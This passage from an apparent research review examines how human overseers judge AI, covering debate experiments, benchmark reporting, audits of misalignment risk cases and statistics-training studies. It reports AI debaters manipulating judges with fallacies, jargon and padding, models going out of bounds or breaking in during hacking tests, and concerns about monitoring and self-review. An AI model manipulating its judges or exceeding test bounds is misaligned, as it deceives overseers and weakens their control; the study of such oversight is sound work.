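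In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used one of four tricks: anchoring the judge on early information, slipping in logical fallacies, writing in professional jargon, or making its case longer. The trick sometimes helped the side that named the real culprit and sometimes the other side. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a side that would otherwise have won half the time would win about 59% of the time.

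The estimates for the separate tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant alone. Fewer people saw each trick, so the lack of significance doesn't show that any of them was harmless. The figure for length is also hard to interpret, because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, and judges may have been right to give it some weight.

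Liu and colleagues also chose debates in which the tricks were likely to work. They told the debaters to use the tricks, then showed each debate to six AI models and kept it only if the trick changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of what such rhetoric can do, and the experiment does not measure how often a model would use it unprompted.

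A larger difference in the same data has weaker support. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial effect of speaking order. But they fixed the order within each story, so the comparison is between two stories in which that side spoke first and two in which it spoke second. The same gap could appear if the first pair of stories were easier to solve. The effective sample size for this question is therefore closer to four stories than to 369 people.

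The main result is less vulnerable to this problem because both sides got the tricks in every story. Its interval may still be somewhat too narrow, because several people judged the same debate but the analysis treats their verdicts as independent.

After giving their verdicts, only 30% of judges could say which side had used a trick, and 11% could name the trick. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the trick may have protected them. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have decided against a side first and found fault with it afterwards.

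### A debate that helped

A second experiment from October 2026, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had a more hopeful result. It covered ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Human judges chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Other judges questioned a single adviser that argued for one of the statements, true or false, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

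The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, few enough that chance could explain the difference between their final scores. The debate group also started unusually low, although Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the judges to hold the correct general belief about their subject. If that low start was partly bad luck, the group would tend to score higher the second time even if the debate didn't help.

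However, Carro and colleagues had four other groups read debates before discussing them or answering a related question. After the debate, accuracy in every group was above half, ranging from 54% to 63%. The gain from debate is therefore probably real, but it may be smaller than 16 points.

Carro and colleagues compared the same people before and after a debate in which neither side was told to use tricks. Both sides wrote at the same time, and the researchers swapped the order in which the arguments appeared, which removes any consistent advantage from going first. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tricks, but never measured what a judge would have thought without any debate. So a debate can bring people closer to the truth on average and still be open to manipulation. If both effect sizes held on the same task, a debater using good tricks to argue a false case could cancel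 about half of the gain.

Combining judges' separate votes worked better than relying on one judge. In small groups whose members had each read the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which in the discussion groups was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it. But Carro and colleagues computed the votes from judgements they had already collected, so the voting result is not new evidence that debate works.

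The judges in these debates had no track record to rely on. Both sides had the same standing, and the single adviser argued for an assigned statement, so always agreeing with it would have been no more accurate than tossing a coin. Recchia and colleagues' judges, however, knew that the model was usually right. Most raters are in that position, so they are more tempted to defer than the debate judges were.

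### What published evaluations leave out

People who write up evaluations have more time and training than these judges, but their reports often lack basic statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that summarises the review, only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other papers could not tell whether the reported differences were due to chance.

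Another 27% of the benchmarks drew at least partly on convenience samples, meaning whatever test items were easiest to obtain, and some papers had both faults. Adding more items of the same kind would not fix this, because the law of large numbers applies to random samples. A very large set of exam questions gives a precise score on exam questions, but that score may be a poor guide to how well a model handles the requests that users send.

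Bean and colleagues' review covered leading academic conferences between 2018 and 2024. Practice may have improved since then, and the review excludes tests that companies publish without peer review. Kaur checked developers' own documents and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts, which suggests that company reports are no better.

When a report gives the counts, readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves. For example, Anthropic reported that 9 of 43 runs in the UK AISI hacking test went out of bounds. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%, which is wide but rules out both "almost never" and "most of the time".

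Even a precise score can mislead someone who uses it to judge something it doesn't measure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

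A reader can't work out how reliable a model is over repeated tries from its accuracy on a single try. If failures were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. If all its failures fell on the same few questions, it would be as reliable over sixteen tries as over one. Testers have to repeat the questions to find out how much the failures cluster.

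Developers often count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several attempts, which can hide the problem altogether. By that measure, the five best models solved every family. The measure is reasonable for judging what a model can do, but it misleads anyone who has to rely on the model every time.

The exam's error rates don't represent easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who never sends the model a picture would probably see a lower error rate than the overall one.

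### Audits with missing evidence

An auditor has to weigh very different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three that the company uses: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to draw out bad behaviour. Each has its own blind spots, and auditors have no formula for deciding how much a clean result on one should offset a worrying result on another.

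In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review of Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

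A likelihood ratio can express that last doubt. Suppose an assessment would conclude "low risk" 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 80% of the time if it were high. A "low risk" conclusion would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Jurkovic and colleagues gave no such numbers, but they were right to ask how the report would have looked if its conclusion were false.

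The reviewers had seen examples left out of the public report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have reasoned perfectly and still overrated the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows how an overseer could count the same evidence several times. All four incidents Anthropic found happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. An auditor can learn something from each incident about how Claude behaves when it is wrongly told that it is offline. But as evidence of how often test environments leak onto the internet, the incidents are closer to one observation than to four.

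Another possible case is in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but if the worry is that Claude models share a hidden flaw, an auditor should not count Claude's approval as an independent second opinion.

### Which mistakes a statistics lesson could reach

Several of these mistakes are statistical. The freelancer who took a fruitless search as proof misjudged a likelihood ratio. Reporting benchmark scores without margins of error ignores sample size, and a reader who treats a single-try score as a measure of reliability overlooks the correlation between failures. Treating four related incidents as independent is double counting. Short lessons could cover all of these mistakes, and the people who made them usually had the numbers they needed or could have got them.

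Deference is harder to classify. A judge who can't check an answer but knows that the model is right three times in four should give the answer a 75% chance of being correct. A perfectly effective lesson in base rates might therefore have raised the accuracy of Recchia and colleagues' judges from 71% to 75% in the first experiment, and by a point or two in the second. But judges who reached 75% by always agreeing with the model would have caught none of its errors, and the purpose of having judges is to catch errors. A lesson for overseers would have to focus on how strong the evidence from a particular check is, and on which checks are likely to expose a mistake.

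There is also a little evidence on whether people who are good with numbers judge AI better. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between numeracy and accuracy was 0.25, which means numeracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between judges. Numeracy did not predict performance once the researchers allowed for other factors. But each person answered only four questions, which makes individual scores very noisy and could hide a stronger link. The correlation also can't show whether training the judges would make them more accurate.

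Statistical training would not counter most persuasive tactics. Liu and colleagues' debaters drew on seven logical fallacies, and a statistics lesson would address two of them, generalising from too few cases and assuming that whatever came first was the cause. It would not help with straw men or false dilemmas, and it offers no obvious defence against jargon or padding. The judges' focus may have mattered more. Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. However, nobody has shown that telling people to look at physical evidence would help.

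Statistical training cannot supply missing expertise either. Most of the wrong answers that Recchia and colleagues' freelancers missed concerned law, surgery or an unfamiliar language, and knowing more statistics would not have taught them those subjects. Training might still have led them to report less confidence, which would help a developer who gives more weight to confident raters. Carro and colleagues found some support for this weighting. Among people who had read a debate, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident.

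The mistakes in published evaluations are statistical, but ignorance may not be the cause. Many of the researchers who write benchmark papers must know how to calculate a margin of error. They may leave it out because reviewers don't ask for it or because it would make a new result look less impressive. Training them would help little, but a journal or conference could require the figure. Training is more likely to help readers, who can discount a claim if they know its margin of error is missing.

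Auditors already know much of what a short course would teach, and their problem is often getting the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an earlier audit, assesses whether the information was adequate separately from whether the analysis was rigorous. Training is relevant to the analysis, but it can't recover information that a company has removed.

Even full access can leave people unsure what the evidence shows. After METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, both the auditors and the company's researchers remained very unsure how to combine the evidence. Knowing how to discount dependent evidence would help with part of that task, but deciding what an ambiguous finding means would still take knowledge of the research.

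## Experiments that taught people about sample size

A short lesson might teach people not to judge from too few cases, and psychologists have tested such lessons since the 1980s. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (*The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, 1986) taught adults and teenagers the law of large numbers in about 25 minutes, then asked them about slot machines, car repairs and choosing a college.

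Many psychologists at the time thought people solve everyday problems with rules tied to particular subjects, so a lesson about urns would help only with problems about urns. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, had argued instead that people already have rough statistical intuitions, which they use mainly when the sampling is clear, when chance plainly plays a part, or when their culture expects it. If these intuitions are general, a lesson about urns should also improve reasoning about colleges.

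### A lesson with gumballs

The 347 paid participants in the first experiment were 229 adults and 118 high school students from suburban New Jersey. Nearly all the adults were women without full-time jobs outside the home. Participants came in groups of four to six, and the researchers randomly assigned each group to one of five treatments.

One treatment taught the rule itself. People read four pages about sampling, with an urn of 70% blue and 30% red gumballs as the example. The experimenter then drew from a real urn with the same mix, taking four samples each of one, four and 25 gumballs. A blackboard showed how far each sample was from the true 70%, and the larger samples were closer on average.

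A second treatment consisted of three worked examples. In one, a law firm hires two graduates of little-known law schools, both do excellent work, and a partner concludes that such graduates are as able as those from famous schools. The model answer compares the two lawyers to two gumballs. Even if only 40% of such graduates were excellent, there would be a 16% chance that both hires were, so the result would be no great surprise.

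Another worked problem is about a ballet director who hires the most brilliant dancers at auditions and later finds that most are only a little better than the rest. The director thinks they are afraid of success, but an audition is a small sample of a person's dancing, so many brilliant auditions are partly luck, and later performances will usually look more ordinary. The third problem contrasts a large study of baseball players with a theory that has no data behind it.

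A third treatment combined the rule with the examples. A fourth gave people only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example about opinion polls. A control group received no training.

### Eighteen problems and a three-point score

Everyone then had 80 minutes to write answers to 18 problems. Six made the role of chance obvious, for instance with a lottery or a shaken jar of pennies. Another six concerned things people can measure, such as exam results or car repairs, and the last six concerned personal impressions. The law of large numbers applied to 15 of the problems. The other three described samples that were large but biased.

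In one problem, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each. An old man who has played them for years has told him that the left machine gives an even chance and the right one is fixed against the player. Keith loses on the left, wins on the right, and decides that the old man had it backwards.

An answer scored 1 if it made no use of chance, variation or sample size. It scored 2 if it used a statistical idea vaguely or wrongly, for example by saying that Keith and the old man had each been lucky on a different machine. It scored 3 if it applied the law of large numbers correctly, for example by pointing out that Keith had only a handful of plays to compare with the old man's years of experience. Four coders who scored the same 300 answers all agreed on 86% of them. One of the four then scored the whole set without knowing who had received which lesson.

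Fong and colleagues report how often people gave a statistical answer (scored 2 or 3) and what share of those answers were good (scored 3). Multiplying the two gives the share of all answers that were good.

| Treatment | Statistical answers | Good, as a share of these | Good, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence reminder | 44% | 58% | 25% |
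| Rule | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked problems | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and worked problems | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The full lesson doubled the share of good answers, but more than half were still not good. The reminder had no detectable effect, which suggests that the lesson did more than remind people of the law.

People gave statistical answers to 75% of the problems with obvious chance, 48% of those about measurable things and 33% of those about impressions. But when they did use statistics, their answers were about equally good on all three types. The difficulty with impressions therefore seems to be noticing that the law of large numbers applies. An overseer who judges a model from a few chats may have the same difficulty, since nothing in a conversation looks like random sampling. Encouragingly, the lesson raised the rate of statistical answers about as much for impressions as for obvious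 chance, although all the worked problems were about measurable things.

### Does the subject of the examples matter?

Fong and colleagues tested this with 166 students at the University of Michigan. Three groups got the full lesson, each with a different type of worked example, and a control group got no lesson. The control group gave statistical answers 53% of the time, compared with 72% for students whose examples involved obvious chance, 81% for those whose examples were about measurable things and 79% for those whose examples were about impressions. Of the statistical answers, 47% were good in the control group and 66% to 70% were good in the trained groups.

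Students did no better on the type of problem they had studied than on the others. Those who had studied lottery-like examples did slightly worse on lottery-like problems than the other trained groups. Fong and colleagues thought that narrower subjects might have given a different result, since their three types were very broad. People also took the test straight after the lesson, with the rule fresh in their minds. The result may not mean, then, that any clear examples would do in a course for overseers.

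Their third experiment had no lesson and compared people who had already studied different amounts of statistics. Participants were asked why a businesswoman who often has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she goes back. Only 5% of students with no college statistics gave a statistical answer, such as that she was lucky the first time. Among technical staff at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates and had taken many statistics courses, 80% gave one.

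In another version, a businessman in Japan can't read the menu and orders by dropping a pencil on it. This made the role of chance obvious, and the share of untrained students who gave statistical answers rose from 5% to 50%. However, only about 10% of their statistical answers were good, compared with almost 80% of the scientists'. A cue can prompt people to think about chance, but it can't give them an understanding they lack. The scientists also differed from the students in ability and experience, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from statistics courses.

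### When "too small" is the wrong answer

People who have just learned to distrust small samples may start to distrust large ones. Fong and colleagues could check for this on seven problems with large enough samples. Whether or not people had been trained, almost nobody called the sample too small on three of the problems, and about 10% did on a fourth. On the other three, about 16% of trained people made this mistake, compared with about 10% of untrained people.

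In one of these problems, a tax auditor has checked 4,000 randomly chosen returns, and her boss insists that checking more would prove her wrong. People who had learned only the rule were more likely to side with the boss than those who had also seen worked problems. Fong and colleagues suggest that people can learn from the rule that larger samples are better, but not how large is large enough, while one of the worked problems included a sample that was large enough.

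An overseer can do as much harm by dismissing good evidence as by trusting bad evidence. Suppose a test finds that a model gives dangerous advice in 40 of 2,000 conversations. A reviewer who dismisses this result because 2,000 is a tiny fraction of all conversations has ignored a sound warning. If the same reviewer rejects an equally large test with a reassuring result, the developer pays for more testing and users wait longer for a safe model. A habit of doubt can also hide a reviewer's motives, because asking for more data is a respectable way to avoid an unwelcome finding.

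Whether the lesson does more good than harm depends on how often people see inadequate samples. Averaged over the three trained groups, it added about 15 good answers per hundred where the law of large numbers applied, and about 6 wrong dismissals per hundred on the three problems where overuse rose. If a wrong dismissal matters as much as a good answer and those three problems are typical, the harm would exceed the benefit once adequate samples were more than two or three times as common as inadequate ones. The lesson would do less harm if all seven problems are typical. But automated tests of AI often use thousands of prompts, so some auditors may well see more adequate samples than inadequate ones, at least in terms of size.

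### What the scores measured

The trained groups read in their booklet that the law might help with many of the problems, a strong hint about what the experimenters wanted. Fong and colleagues report that the reminder group got similar encouragement and did not improve, so the hint alone can't explain the result. But people can infer much more about the purpose of the study from 25 minutes of training with an urn and a blackboard than from one sentence, and the training also gave them the vocabulary for a high-scoring answer.

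The scoring raises a bigger doubt, because it rewarded statistical content rather than correct conclusions. One participant answered the slot machine problem by saying that Keith had reasoned badly if the old man's information was accurate, but that the old man might have been deceiving him. This answer scored 1, even though it is reasonable to wonder whether a stranger in a gas station is lying.

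In another problem, 85 of 120 school systems that had gone "back to basics" improved, compared with 40 of 120 that had not done so. A board member objects that schools willing to change their curriculum probably have more energetic staff and would have improved anyway. Fong and colleagues classed this problem as one that sets a plausible theory without data against a large sample. But the objection is a good one, and adding more schools would not answer it. Under the published definitions, a person who agreed with the board member without mentioning chance or sample size would also have scored 1, unless the coders' guidebook made an exception.

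In the third worked problem, the same fault is part of the lesson. A student finds that 68% of 110 baseball players performed better after they married, and concludes that marriage helps. A league official thinks that family duties must make players worse. According to the model answer, a sample of 110 is extremely accurate, so marriage generally improves players' performance. But the players may have married at an age when most players are still improving. To find out, the student would need to compare them with unmarried players of the same age. An auditor who learned this lesson might trust a huge safety test that had no proper comparison.

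Keith and the school board are fictional, so the experiments also can't show whether trained people would lose less money on slot machines or choose better schools. Fong and colleagues deliberately left out problems so hard that almost no untrained person would think of statistics. Their results show that a short lesson makes people use sample size in their explanations much more often, and usually more correctly, but not how often the lesson leads to a better decision.

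### Better explanations, similar verdicts

Later researchers repeated the main result in three experiments, in which they taught the law of large numbers to 276 university, secondary and middle school students in ordinary classrooms. The students reasoned more statistically about everyday problems, including problems with different topics and structures. Fong and colleagues had earlier found gains after a full statistics course, using a disguised telephone survey to measure them.

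Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, repeated the beads-in-a-jar lesson and added a new measure. British undergraduates read short arguments about people in various occupations. Some arguments fitted common stereotypes. Others contradicted them, such as the argument that aerobics instructors are unhealthy because one instructor smoked and lived on fried food. The students rated each argument's strength and then explained their rating in writing.

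Without training, students noticed small samples mainly when they disliked the conclusion. In the second of two experiments, with 90 students, untrained students' explanations scored 3.0 out of 6 for statistical reasoning on arguments that went against the stereotype, but 1.9 on arguments that agreed with it. After the lesson, both scores were above 4.5 and the gap disappeared. A third group got no lesson but read detailed instructions to set their beliefs aside. Their explanations were hardly more statistical than those of the untrained students.

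Trained students still rated the arguments they found believable as much stronger, at 11.8 out of 27 compared with 7.0 for the others, even though the evidence was equally thin. They could explain why one aerobics instructor proves nothing, but their beliefs still affected their ratings. Developers often collect only a rater's score, without an explanation. From the scores alone, they might miss most of what the lesson had achieved, or find that it had achieved little of what they wanted.

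Neilens also tested whether trained students overused what they had learned about sample size, by giving students nine descriptions of experiments with flawed designs. In one, a researcher judges how politely people from four occupations talk to strangers, but has the builders talk to a man and everyone else to a woman. Trained students were no better than untrained ones at finding the flaws. They wrongly named a small sample as the flaw in 9% of these problems in Neilens's first experiment and 11% in the second, while untrained students never did. About half of the trained students made this mistake at least once in the first experiment, and 60% did in the second.

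Yet the trained students rated the flawed experiments as more valid than the untrained students did. On topics where they had no strong beliefs, trained students' ratings averaged 13.9 out of 27 in the first training experiment, compared with 9.9 for untrained students, and the gap was similar in the second. Neilens suspects that the trained students noticed the fairly large number of people in each flawed experiment and were reassured. This may be the more worrying side effect for people who audit AI. All the prompts in a test of thousands can share the same design flaw, and an auditor who has just been taught to look at sample size may check everything else less carefully.

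### Learning by watching data arrive

Statisticians sometimes suggest that people would understand small samples better if they saw many of them. *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022) tested this with an online game. The 100 participants had all studied life or social sciences at university for at least a term. In each of 80 rounds, they saw dots for a treatment group and a control group, and had to decide whether the treatment really worked.

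Each round began with 10 dots per group. Players could answer at once or wait while the number of dots doubled every two seconds, up to 320. Half the rounds had no real effect. The other half had a modest one (d = 0.3), so small samples often suggested the wrong answer. Players won money for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones, and they saw the full data after each answer.

The players earned more in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples. The players who said this did wait longer as the game went on, and they were more accurate by the end.

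The players took a multiple-choice quiz with six questions about sample size before and after the game, and their scores did not improve. The average score before the game was below 2 out of 6, when guessing would have given 1.5. Players who had learned most from the game gained no more on the quiz than the others. One question asked whether a large or a small sample is more likely to have an unusual average. The players had seen dozens of examples of this during the game, but the most common answer, both before and after it, was that the size makes no difference.

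Other wrong answers showed the opposite mistake. Two questions asked whether a group of animals had been poisoned. When the sample was 10 animals, most people correctly said that the researchers should test more. When it was 160 and the evidence was overwhelming, the most common answer was still to test another 100. These people asked for more data whatever the sample size, so their correct answers to the first question didn't show that they understood small samples.

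The study could have missed a small benefit. Bishop and colleagues calculated that it had a good chance of detecting a gain of two questions if at least a third of the players learned something, but less than an even chance of detecting a gain of one. The game also did not explain the principle, and they suggest that practice with simulated data may need to be combined with explicit teaching. That fits Fong and colleagues' result, since their lesson explained the principle and the improvement spread to new problems.

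But the two studies also used very different tests. Fong and colleagues gave credit for mentioning sample size in an essay, while Bishop and colleagues used a quiz with right and wrong answers, in which some questions required judging whether a given sample was large enough. No one in either study took Bishop's quiz after Fong's lesson, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the teaching and how much from the test.

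Other studies that Bishop and colleagues discuss also had mixed results. Yoon and colleagues (2021) improved people's scores by instructing them, having them play a game, or having them watch someone else play it. Their questions were fairly general, such as whether a girl who scores twice in her first football match will be her team's top scorer for the season. Long interactive training by Well and colleagues (1990) improved people's understanding of sample size but not their answers about how much averages vary. Many thought the question was about how much individuals vary. In *Prior Training Studies*, Sedlmeier reviewed experiments on teaching several kinds of statistical reasoning, including the effect of sample size. He found that their designs and measures differed too much to combine in one overall analysis, so there is no single effect size for such lessons.

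### The same problem with an AI model in it

None of these lessons or tests involved AI, but the problems are easy to adapt. A trial might start with red-teamers and auditors, who draw conclusions about a whole model, because sample size matters more to them than to raters who score one answer at a time. Here is a version of the slot machine problem.

A charity is choosing between two chatbot models for its health advice line. An outside tester asked each model 2,000 questions drawn at random from real calls. The first model gave dangerous advice 12 times and the second 40 times. Before the charity signs a contract, its safety officer tries ten questions on each model. The first model recommends an overdose of a common painkiller, and the second makes no mistakes. The officer recommends the second model, reasoning that she has seen firsthand which one is dangerous. Is this good reasoning?

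A poor answer would be that the officer may have been unlucky, that chatbots make random mistakes, and that nobody can tell which model is safer. This would score 2 on Fong and colleagues' scale because it mentions chance, even though it dismisses the evidence from the 2,000 questions as well as the ten.

A good answer would be that ten questions are far too few to outweigh 2,000. If the second model gives dangerous advice 2% of the time, as the large test suggests, it will get through ten questions without giving any about 82% of the time. The first model's bad answer was unlucky, but the gap between 12 and 40 in the large test is too large to be due to chance, so the charity should prefer the first model. The officer should still report the painkiller answer, because it is a real fault, however rare, and the developer can fix it.

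To catch overuse, the trial would need a second version in which the 2,000 questions came from a medical exam instead of real calls. The right criticism of that version would be that callers don't phrase their questions the way an exam does. A trained auditor could miss this by focusing on sample size, and either object that 2,000 questions are too few or decide that they are plenty.

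## Experiments that taught people to use base rates

Lessons about sample size teach people how far to trust a count, but to judge one alarming case, such as a transcript that a monitor has flagged, they also need the base rate. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been working on how to teach people to use base rates. Most of their lessons replace percentages with counts of cases and arrange the counts in a diagram.

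### The flagged transcript as a classroom exercise

The auditor's monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts and 5% of good ones. If 1 transcript in 100 is bad, how likely is a flagged transcript to be bad?

A trainee starts a tree with a round number of transcripts, such as 10,000, that is large enough to keep the later counts whole. These branch into 100 bad transcripts and 9,900 good ones. The monitor flags 90 of the bad transcripts and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the good ones by mistake and correctly leaves 9,405 alone. The trainee then divides the 90 bad transcripts that were flagged by the total of 585 flagged transcripts, and finds that about 15% of flagged transcripts are bad.

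Natural frequencies like these include the base rate, because the number of false alarms (495) depends on the number of good transcripts (9,900). With only the percentages, 90% and 5%, it's easy to forget that they describe groups of very different sizes.

*How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns in the wrong answers people give to such problems. The auditor's mistaken answer of 90% is only the monitor's hit rate. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate gives 85%. An answer of 0.9% is the share of all transcripts that are both bad and flagged, and someone who answers 1% has repeated the base rate and ignored the flag.

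Teachers use several diagrams to show the counts. A frequency grid has one small square per case, which becomes impractical when bad cases are rare. A double tree adds branches below the ordinary tree that combine the four groups into 585 flagged and 9,415 unflagged transcripts, so the trainee can read off the answer for either kind. A unit square shows the groups as areas. In this example, the bad transcripts would be a strip 1% of the width, with nine-tenths of it shaded to mark those flagged.

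The older method teaches trainees to put the percentages straight into Bayes' rule. This gives the same 15%, so the two methods differ only in how well people learn and remember them.

### Why the formula fades

*Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 2001) compared teaching people to insert probabilities into Bayes' formula with teaching them to build grids or trees of natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) summarises the results. Almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Just after the lesson, people who had learned the formula solved about 60%, and those who had learned to use frequencies solved 75% to 90%. Both groups could also solve problems they had not seen before.

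Five weeks later, the formula group had dropped to around 20%, while the frequency groups were still highly accurate. But when the researchers offered rewards for good performance, people trained on the formula still solved about 70% of the problems, and some said in interviews that they had reviewed the material to earn the bonus. A developer could presumably get the same result by paying its raters to take a refresher, though an unpaid reminder might not have the same effect.

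Other researchers found a similar pattern. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught 113 students to solve a mammogram problem with the formula, a two-by-two table, a grid or a tree. All four groups did equally well on new problems immediately afterward, but four weeks later the formula group solved fewer than the others. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage gave medical students a one-hour classroom tutorial. Fenwick and colleagues report that two months later, 47% of those who had learned frequency trees could solve a problem, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. Both groups had started at 3% or below. The frequency-tree tutorial was worth the hour, but more than half of the students who took it still could not interpret a test result.

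Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's explanation was that people find counts of events easier than percentages because the human mind evolved to deal with counts. Two later experiments in the same review make that less convincing. Sirota and colleagues trained students with diagrams, describing the problems to one group as frequencies and to another as chances. Between 64% and 74% of answers were right after training and about 55% a week later, and the wording made no apparent difference. The data were five times as probable if the two wordings worked equally well as if they did not. Perhaps people only need to see which group is part of which, and a good diagram can show that with or without counts.

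Kim and colleagues taught South Korean medical students either frequency trees or the formula, and both groups reached about 86%. Students new to the subject gained more from the trees, but those who had already seen the formula often did as well or better using it. A rater who has forgotten school mathematics might therefore need a tree, but an auditor with a statistics degree may not.

### An ordinary statistics class

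In *Question Format and Representations*, Kaplan and Du (2009) tried to reproduce the laboratory findings in a large introductory course at an American university. Kaplan, who taught the course, worked through the examples in class with counts and tree diagrams, and told students that the main rule was to draw a picture. Students also did one homework problem that required a tree diagram, and 76% solved it, possibly with help from textbooks and classmates.

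About three weeks after the lessons, the midterm included a problem about a company that tests new employees to predict who will quit within a year. The test predicts that 25 in 100 will leave, and 20 of them do. It predicts that the other 75 will stay, but 15 of them leave. If an employee leaves, how likely is it that the test predicted it? The answer is 20 out of 35, or 57%. Only 40% of the students got it right, and 53% solved a similar problem on the final exam.

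Kaplan and Du randomly gave students one of three versions of each exam problem. One used percentages, another used counts that fitted inside one another as in the example, and the third used counts that didn't fit together as neatly. On the midterm, 42%, 40% and 36% of students solved these versions respectively. The order was reversed on the final, at 47%, 54% and 58%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 22 to 45 students per version, a moderate effect could have been missed. It's also plausible that the format mattered less because everyone had already learned to turn percentages into counts.

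Among students who completed a tree diagram, 53% solved the midterm problem and 72% solved the final one. Among those who drew no tree, none solved the midterm problem and 12% solved the final one. The students chose whether to draw a tree, and those who understood the problem were probably more likely to finish the drawing. Kaplan and Du, who call their study a pilot, warn against reading the link as cause and effect.

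The class had no untrained group, so its results can't show how much the teaching helped. Its scores were well below those of Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's frequency groups, but they may be a better guide to what a busy organisation would get from a lecture, one exercise and no further practice.

### Better numbers or better-trained people

Some of the improvement in these studies comes from how the numbers are presented and needs no lesson. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers in which people saw the same kind of problem either as percentages or as natural frequencies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, on average, 4% of people solved the percentage version and 24% solved the frequency version. Adding a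 diagram raised these figures to 26% and 47%.

About three-quarters of people still fail when they get natural frequencies (counts rather than percentages) without a diagram. Weber and colleagues found that many of them had converted the counts back into percentages and then failed at the harder calculation. The general public may do even worse than this average. *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* reports three studies in which only 14% to 17% of participants solved problems stated in natural frequencies, a rate it describes as typical of online studies. Many raters come from the same kind of online platform as these participants.

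Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 medical students before and after a one-hour session, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the format. The instructors spent ten minutes explaining the rule and the frequency tree. Students then worked in small groups for half an hour on real medical tests and presented their results to the class. Neither test problem was about medicine. One gave percentages of red and poisonous mushrooms, and the other gave counts of men in a village choir.

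| | Before the session | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in percentages | 36% | 64% |
| Problem in natural frequencies | 68% | 89% |

On these figures, presenting the numbers as counts helped about as much as training alone, and combining the two helped most. Feufel and colleagues conclude that medical schools should teach the method and that test results should also be reported as counts.

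The design makes both effects hard to measure exactly. In the choir problem, students had to say how many of 400 men are in the choir, when 100 are and 300 are not. The mushroom problem takes more steps even after a trainee has converted it, so part of the 32-point gap before training may be due to the problem's difficulty rather than its format. The students also saw the same two problems twice, and there was no untrained group for estimating how much they would have improved through practice alone. Feufel and colleagues point out that 30% of the students went from wrong to right on the mushroom problem and only 1.4% went the other way. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be random fluctuation, but practice could produce the same pattern.

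Even so, a developer could easily act on this. If a monitoring tool showed "90 of the last 585 flags were real", raters would not have to work out the share of real flags from an error rate and a base rate. But somebody would first have to check those 585 flags.

### Four courses of half an hour

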